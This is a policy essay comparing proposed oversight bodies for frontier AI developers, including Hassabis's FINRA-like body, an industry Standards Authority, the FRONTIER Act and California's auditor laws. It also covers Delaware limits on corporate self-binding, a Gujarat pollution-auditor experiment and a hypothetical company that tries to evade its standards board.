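Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave the idea of an industry body new momentum in July 2026. He wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI with all the brain's cognitive abilities was "probably only a few short years away". He ran Google's AI work at the time, but gave up that role in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

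His standards body would resemble FINRA, with backing from the US government and funding from AI companies. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. It would test the most advanced models for deceptive behaviour and for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being released in the United States.

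TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. It also points out that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. A ban on American sales would give the body some leverage, but much less over a model that anyone can download. Once the scheme became compulsory, the body's decisions would probably need government review, as FINRA's expulsions do now.

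In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was weighing a version of this, a FINRA-like regulator that would report to the SEC, according to a CNN story carried by Scripps News. By September, Gadinis described the Treasury's plan as a body reporting to a Treasury official. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic carried on without the government.

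OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with other leading AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details come from anonymous sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. None of the three had publicly confirmed a launch by early December.

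The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that its enforcement powers remained undefined. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that it would specify how companies should carry out the safety promises they had already made. This is close to what a standards board does, but without a penalty for breaking a promise, the authority could end up like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

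The companies' working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which already does some testing. It was considering candidates for the leading posts including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, a science adviser to President Biden. It had not yet contacted some of the people on its list.

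### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require outside assessment. Its main sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Obernolte introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It was still before Congress in September, when OpenAI endorsed its requirement for independent audits but not the whole bill (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

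*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, gives the most detailed description. Large developers would have to publish a framework covering which dangers would count as catastrophic, the security of their models and decisions about release. An auditor would check every year whether they had followed it. "Very large" developers would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organisation". These are developers with revenue above $5 billion that spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The organisation would judge whether the framework, followed exactly as written, would keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, including risk from models used only inside the company.

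This second check addresses a problem that ordinary compliance audits cannot, that of a company weakening its own rules. After Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, a compliance auditor could have applied only the weaker rule, whereas a verifier under the FRONTIER Act could report that the rule was inadequate. Adequacy is hard to judge, however. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

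The Commerce Department would license the verifiers through a new under secretary, and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. The government could also impose emergency restrictions when a catastrophe was imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this model of private verification, supports the bill but wants officials to have more ways to make a company close a known gap earlier. Without such powers, a company could dispute a serious weakness for months after a verifier reported it.

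### California's rules for AI auditors

California has gone furthest in legislating, though its laws regulate the auditors more than the companies they audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. One, SB 813, requires a state agency to designate independent verification organisations with proven expertise. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire one. Developers that do can pay market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive. This is a much smaller reward for developers than the protection Ball proposed.

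The other law, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register. Auditors cannot review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the developer within the past 12 months. The 12-month rule covers people who move from a developer to its auditor, whereas KPMG got its stolen inspection lists by hiring from its own regulator.

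Registration becomes compulsory in 2029, but on 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to open the registry in 2027 and publish its criteria for verification organisations by May that year. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that he also asked for recommendations by 16 November on stronger measures, including placing these organisations inside frontier AI companies.

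The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because it expected separate California standards to add to a patchwork of rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported them. Congress could settle part of that dispute by passing the FRONTIER Act, which would override some state law.

In the next table, "open" means that the plan, or the published accounts of it, leave the question unsettled.

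| Question | Hassabis's body | Standards Authority | FRONTIER Act verifiers | California's verification organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Open, but independent experts hold a majority | Founding companies are considering the first leaders; later appointments open | Commerce Department licenses them; developers hire them | State agency designates them; developers may hire them |
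| Who can remove, and why? | Open | Open | Commerce Department can revoke a licence for poor work | Agency can end a designation, for example over a conflict of interest |
| Who pays? | AI companies | Open | Developers, under conflict-of-interest rules | Developers, whatever the result |
| Who writes the standard? | The body | The authority | Congress sets the general test; developers write their frameworks | State law sets duties; organisations propose their methods |
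| Who controls evaluators? | The body does the testing | It would certify auditors; its own testing role is open | Developers choose from licensed verifiers | Developers choose from designated organisations |
| What follows a finding? | Nothing binding at first; later, no American release without a pass | Open | Emergency restrictions if catastrophe is imminent; earlier remedies weaker | No general duty to act; the audit can count in a lawsuit |

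### Meta's opposition

Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg called President Trump in the summer of 2026 and advised him against a standards body, according to a Politico report relayed by Scripps News. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also opposed the administration's plan. 李 reports that their opposition stalled the draft executive order, and that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

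Meta was resisting a fairly mild form of regulation, since industry would have run either of the bodies under discussion (Constantin 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord later that month, and its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards (National Law Review, *Trump's AI Accord*). But a company can sign a voluntary accord and still oppose a body with power to stop a release.

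The Standards Authority's founders do not expect to include Meta in the first round of assessments, although they might later if its models become capable enough. A voluntary body can do little about a company that declines to join. To address this, Hassabis proposed eventually making the tests compulsory, which would require the government support that Zuckerberg argued against.

### Private body or state regulator

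Other critics think an industry body would be too weak. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he, Hassabis and Altman all wanted outsiders to test models before release, so they differed mainly over who should have the final say. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants government reviews of the most advanced models because he thinks private audits are not enough. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler also doubts that companies will put the public interest first on their own.

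*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes a government regulator whose safety standards could never fall below a level already reached. This restriction, the most useful detail in these plans, would stop a company or a regulator friendly to it from relaxing a rule just before the rule applied. It could also lock in a test that researchers later found to be useless.

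Gadinis replies that after *Trump v. Slaughter* no new federal agency would be independent of the president. The SEC remade the PCAOB in January 2026, which supports his concern. The FRONTIER Act would have the same problem, because an under secretary who serves the president would decide which verifiers keep their licences.

But a private body is independent of the companies only if its founding documents make it so. Its founders could protect members from dismissal and commit several years of funding in advance. According to published accounts, the Standards Authority's founders have not promised either. A private board with those protections would answer more of the objections than a voluntary body or an ordinary agency if a statute required companies to meet its standards. It would still need a government willing to enforce them.

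### Large firms, antitrust and the public

Smaller developers fear that the largest companies will write rules only they can afford to follow. Some people in the industry worry that the Standards Authority will shut out open-source developers. Amuse on X makes a similar case about the FRONTIER Act, arguing that if only a few verifiers have licences and each appointment takes months, the delay could work like a ban. The bill's sponsors anticipated some of these concerns by limiting the heaviest duties to very large developers and requiring the government to review competition among verifiers every year. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic projects.

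A shortage of experts makes capture more likely too. The Standards Authority would certify evaluators and set standards for companies such as OpenAI, but its possible science advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. People also move from policy work to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how California should implement its 2025 AI safety law, lists Ball as now at OpenAI and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic's trust had named as a trustee, as now at Anthropic. These moves do not discredit anyone's advice, but they show why a new body would need strict rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods before members could take company jobs.

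Antitrust law may limit what competitors can do together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint promise to slow AI development as an agreement to restrict output. Existing exemptions protect such cooperation only in part, so the law firm recommends involving the government and perhaps seeking legislation. The warning is about agreements to slow development. Companies that only share testing methods would run less risk, but a rule barring them from releasing a model until a joint body approved it would be harder to defend. The Standards Authority faces more antitrust risk than a scheme set up by Congress would, which gives its founders a reason to keep its powers weak.

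Secrecy could undermine any of these plans. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the FRONTIER Act's oversight would begin too late unless companies kept records as events happened. Similarly, the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to ask OpenAI for missing transcripts. In California, verification organisations must report every year on their methods and funding, and must explain any redactions. But SB 813 does not require those reports to include findings about particular companies, so the public may learn more about the auditors than about the AI developers.

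The public has little say in most of the designs. Hassabis reserves places for industry, government and open-source developers, but none specifically for users, workers or people outside the United States. California's agency has to form working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and consult labour and consumer groups as appropriate. Those groups can advise, whereas the unions in the Bangladesh Accord had half the votes.

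## Comparing the designs: tenure, money, evaluators and the duty to respond

This table sets ten of the bodies against the six questions, with appointment and removal in one column.

| Body | Who appoints and removes members? | Who pays? | Who writes the standard? | Who controls evaluators? | What follows a finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times independent directors | Owner nominated, sitting directors approved; owner could not remove them | Owner | Government had to consent to changes | No evaluators | Veto over an editor's dismissal, if anyone proposed one |
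| Public Oversight Board | Members chose one another | Audit firms | Mainly the profession | Other audit firms did the reviews | Advice only |
| PCAOB | SEC, which can dismiss at will | Compulsory fee on public companies and brokers | PCAOB, with SEC approval | Its own inspectors | Fines, bans or delayed publication |
| INPO | Member utilities elect the board every year | Utilities | INPO | Its own teams | Private rating and pressure |
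| FINRA | Public governors must outnumber industry governors | Member firms | FINRA, with SEC approval | Its own examiners | Fines or expulsion, with SEC review |
| Bangladesh Accord | Brands and unions choose equal numbers | Brands, under contract | Brands and unions together | Independent chief inspector | Factory repairs or loses orders; unions can take brands to arbitration |
| Facebook's privacy committee | Board, on independent directors' advice; Zuckerberg's votes decide re-election | Meta | FTC order | Assessor approved by committee and FTC | FTC can seek fines; committee cannot stop a product |
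| Meta's Oversight Board | Members propose, trustees appoint; removal only for misconduct | Meta, through a trust | Meta | No inspectors | Meta obeys rulings on posts and answers advice |
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees choose successors after consulting Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | Anthropic | Nothing automatic; trust can replace directors |
| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI Foundation's board | Unclear | OpenAI | OpenAI | Committee can halt a release |

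Only the PCAOB, INPO, FINRA and the Accord employ their own inspectors. Each oversees many companies, which share the cost. None of the five bodies that oversee a single company employs its own inspectors, and cost can hardly be the reason at a company as large as Meta.

### How far Delaware lets a company bind itself

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law limits how much power they can give to outsiders. Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts a company's board of directors in charge of its business, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding document) provides otherwise. The certificate can give some of the directors' powers to someone else, so a standards board's veto is safer there than in an ordinary contract. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor whose work Caputo discusses, doubts that any safety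 team can survive without power built that deeply into the company's structure.

A Delaware case tested how much control a company can give up by contract. Ken Moelis took his investment bank public in 2014. The day before trading began, the company agreed to get his written consent for eighteen kinds of decision, including its annual budget, any dividend and the appointment of senior officers. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024), Judge J. Travis Laster struck down most of the agreement.

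Laster accepted that ordinary commercial contracts often limit directors, as when a lender restricts dividends. But he held that a contract about who governs the company is invalid if it stops directors "in a very substantial way" from using their own judgement. He upheld Moelis's right to propose candidates for a majority of the board, but not the company's promise that its directors would recommend them. He added that Moelis could have obtained most of what he wanted through the certificate of incorporation, perhaps with "a single golden share".

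Laster did not decide whether a shorter list of consents would have been lawful. A standards board could argue that a veto over unsafe releases covers only one kind of decision. Shareholders could reply that releasing models is most of what an AI company does.

Later in 2024 Delaware's legislature made such contracts much safer. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code now lets a company promise a current or prospective shareholder that it will not take certain actions without the consent of named "persons or bodies". Those persons or bodies apparently need not own shares themselves. Because the promise must be made to a current or prospective shareholder, a union or charity with no shares could not use the section, but a standards board could qualify by holding one share through a trust. The contract also cannot contradict the company's certificate or include any term that would be illegal in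 the certificate, such as permanent seats for directors.

Delaware's Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling on 20 January 2026. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the shareholder sued too late, nine years after the company signed the agreement. The court did not decide whether the agreement broke section 141(a). A shareholder who sues promptly may still be able to defeat a contract that the new section does not cover, and a company that regretted its promise might not defend the case very hard.

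Contracts of this kind may also contain a "fiduciary out", which lets directors act without consent when their legal duties require it. In June 2026, the court in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026) approved a settlement that added a fiduciary out to the founders' rights at the company. The directors must normally give the founders notice and a hearing before using it, and the founders can ask a court whether the decision was reasonable. The same clause in an AI company's contract would weaken a standards board's veto, though the company would normally have to warn the board first.

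The legal basis also determines who can go to court.

| Legal basis | Who can normally sue | Who can end or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Special share | The shareholder, usually a trust | Whoever has the votes to amend the certificate |
| Contract | The parties | The parties, by agreement or by letting it expire |
| Order | The regulator or prosecutor who obtained it | The court or regulator, subject to the order's terms |
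| Statute | The agency, and anyone else the statute names | The legislature |

Public benefit status adds little to these rights. Under the Delaware Code, directors satisfy their duty to balance profit and public benefit if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but need not publish the report or have an outsider certify its performance. Its certificate of incorporation or bylaws can require both, so an AI company could adopt them without new legislation.

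### How long a hostile appointer needs

Suppose a standards board has seven members and decides by majority, and a new chief executive who wants to neutralise it gains the power to fill every vacancy. The chief executive needs four seats, and how long that takes depends on how often seats fall vacant.

| Terms of the seven members | Vacancies | Time to control four seats |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen years, staggered | One every two years | Eight years |
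| Seven years, staggered | One a year | Four years |
| Three years, in three groups | Two or three a year | Two years |
| One year | Seven a year | One year |
| Removal at will | Any number, at any time | No time |

Early departures shorten these periods. With one regular vacancy a year, two unexpected resignations would give the chief executive a majority in two years instead of four. If the standards board needed five votes to find a breach, three friendly members could block every finding, and the chief executive could appoint them in three years even without early departures.

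Delaware lets companies divide their directors into at most three staggered groups, though directors elected by a special share can serve whatever term the certificate of incorporation states. An outside standards board can set longer terms because its members are not directors. But long terms protect members who do the job badly as well as brave ones. The Standard notes that large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards this century, which made them more responsive to shareholders.

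Renewable terms also weaken the protection, because a member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it, especially in the final year. A single long term removes that incentive but forces good members to leave when it ends.

### Money paid in advance

Advance payments, like those to Meta's Oversight Board, protect a board only until the money runs out, so a board also needs a permanent reserve. If the board costs $20 million a year to run, the company could pay $60 million at the start and then $20 million a year, so that the board always had about three years' money in hand. If the company stopped paying, the board could finish its current investigations and tell the public what had happened.

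The reserve should last about as long as the members' terms protect the board from a hostile appointer. If members serve seven-year terms, a three-year reserve would run out before the appointer could replace a majority of them, so the company could defeat the board more quickly by withholding money. A large reserve removes a useful discipline on spending, but the board could publish audited accounts, and an outsider could review its budget without the power to cut it during an investigation.

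### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay evaluators comes from factories in Gujarat, an Indian state where heavily polluting plants must submit an environmental audit each year. Plants normally hired their own auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, which suggests that some auditors were skipping some measurements.

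Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this system at random for about half of 473 plants. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010. For the chosen plants, they made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
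2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks most closely earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. The changes cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same season, and they too reported more honestly at plants that had not hired them. At least part of the improvement therefore came from better incentives rather than from more honest auditors.

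Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly in waste water and at the dirtiest plants. But the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly over. Better audits seem to have reduced pollution mostly where plants expected a serious penalty.

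The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. The estimated fall in pollution shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings count for less, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

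Some of this should carry over to AI. A standards board could pay evaluators from a central fund and have a second team repeat a random sample of their tests on a saved copy of the model. Both changes would reduce an evaluator's dependence on the company.

Random assignment would help less, because only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model in depth, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as evaluators of AI companies would. An accuracy bonus would be risky, because nobody can measure a model's tendency to deceive as reliably as sulphur dioxide in a chimney. Evaluators might earn the bonus by agreeing with the second team, even when both were wrong.

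### One finding under two charters

Calder, a hypothetical AI company, has promised to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It plans to release its next model on day 21, but on day 1 an evaluator reports that Calder has skipped the test. The charter that set up Calder's standards board determines what happens next.

| Term | Weak charter | Strong charter |
|---|---|---|
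| Members | Chief executive appoints all seven every year | Members choose successors for single seven-year terms, one seat a year |
| Money | Annual budget | Three years' costs in reserve |
| Evaluators | Calder hires and renews them | Board hires them for three years |
| Redactions | Calder decides | Board decides |
| Changes to commitments | Immediate | Weaker rules wait 90 days and never affect an open finding |
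| Response | "Promptly" | Within ten days, with no release while the finding is open |

Under the weak charter, the evaluator sends the report to Calder's head of safety, who decides whether the board needs to see it. Under the strong one, the board and Calder's directors receive it at the same time.

Calder first tries to delay by asking the evaluator for more detail on day 3 and again on day 9. The weak charter lets it keep doing this until the model is on sale. The strong charter requires an answer by day 11 and blocks the release until the board closes the finding, so delay hurts Calder more than the board.

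On day 6, Calder complains that the report contains confidential information. Under the weak charter, Calder publishes a summary stating that it has "rescheduled an evaluation". Under the strong charter, board members read the full report and Calder's proposed cuts. They agree to remove technical details that could help someone make a weapon, but disclose publicly that Calder skipped the test.

On day 12 Calder rewrites its promise to cover only models "substantially more capable" than the last one. The weak charter allows this at once, and the finding no longer applies because the new model is only slightly better. Under the strong charter the old promise still applies, but Calder can argue that the test is unnecessary, and the board can grant an exception if it publishes its reasons.

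On day 14 Calder stops paying the evaluator's invoices. The weak board loses its evaluator because it has no money of its own, while the strong board pays the invoices from its reserve.

On day 16 the chief executive privately tells the board's chair that she should go, and she resigns. Under the weak charter, the chief executive appoints a successor the next day, and the successor drops the matter. Under the strong charter, the other six members can still decide the case and choose her successor. No charter can force members to stay, but if so many resigned that the board could not meet, the release would remain blocked until new members took office.

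Under the weak charter, Calder releases the model on day 21, and the public never learns about the missing test. Under the strong charter, Calder gives in and runs the test on day 17. The board sends the evaluator back to check the results and closes the finding on day 23. If the model passes, Calder has lost two days. If it fails, the board keeps the release blocked while Calder adds safeguards.

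Calder could also defy the strong charter and release the model on day 21. The trust that holds the board's special share could sue, but it should ask for a court order as soon as it sees Calder preparing to launch. A court can tell Calder to switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The block on release is the most important safeguard in this example, because without it Calder could lose every argument about redactions and money and still launch on time. The example also assumes that the evaluator notices the missing test, but an evaluator who sees only completed tests might not. Calder should therefore have to give evaluators a list of every promised test, with its date and results.

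Strong enforcement could also lead Calder to promise less. A company that expects outsiders to enforce its commitments will ask its lawyers to make them vague. The board could refuse to begin work until Calder had published commitments specific enough to check, but only a law could make a company without a board adopt such commitments.

### Who checks the standards board

The strong charter gives seven unelected people the power to delay a product that millions may want. They could be wrong, for example if Calder did run the test but filed the results under another name. The charter should let Calder ask for a second evaluator within a few days and then appeal to an outside arbitrator. The arbitrator could decide whether the board had enough evidence and stayed within its powers, without having to re-decide the safety question. The appeal must be quick, because a company that wins after a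 year has already missed its planned launch.

Excessive caution is a more persistent problem than simple error. The public will blame board members if they allow a dangerous release, but few people will notice the patients or businesses that a delayed model could have helped. One remedy is to have a block on a release expire after 30 days unless five members vote to renew it and publish their reasons. An overcautious board would then have to justify itself repeatedly. The rule would also let three captured members end any block by refusing to renew it, so it suits a board whose members a company cannot easily replace.

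Members who choose their own successors may gradually recruit people who think alike, or who have ties to a competitor that would gain from a delay. Several groups could share the appointments, as brands and unions did in the Accord. Members should disclose their interests and stand aside from cases that affect them, and an arbitrator or court should be able to remove a member for listed reasons. Outsiders could review the board every few years and publish their findings.

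A narrow remit also gives the company some protection. Laster objected in the Moelis case that directors who need permission for almost everything are no longer really in charge, and the same would be true at an AI company whose standards board could veto any decision it disliked. The decisions of a board limited to published commitments are easier to challenge, because an arbitrator can compare them with a text. But such a board may be unable to stop the company from releasing a model with a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the commitments. For that case, the charter could allow a short emergency block, perhaps of fourteen days, that requires the votes of six of the seven members and triggers an automatic appeal.

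An arbitrator whom neither side can dismiss is a better judge of whether the standards board has gone too far than the company's directors, who could be given the final say through a clause like the one at Goosehead. The directors understand the business and owe legal duties to the company, but they may also gain from the release.
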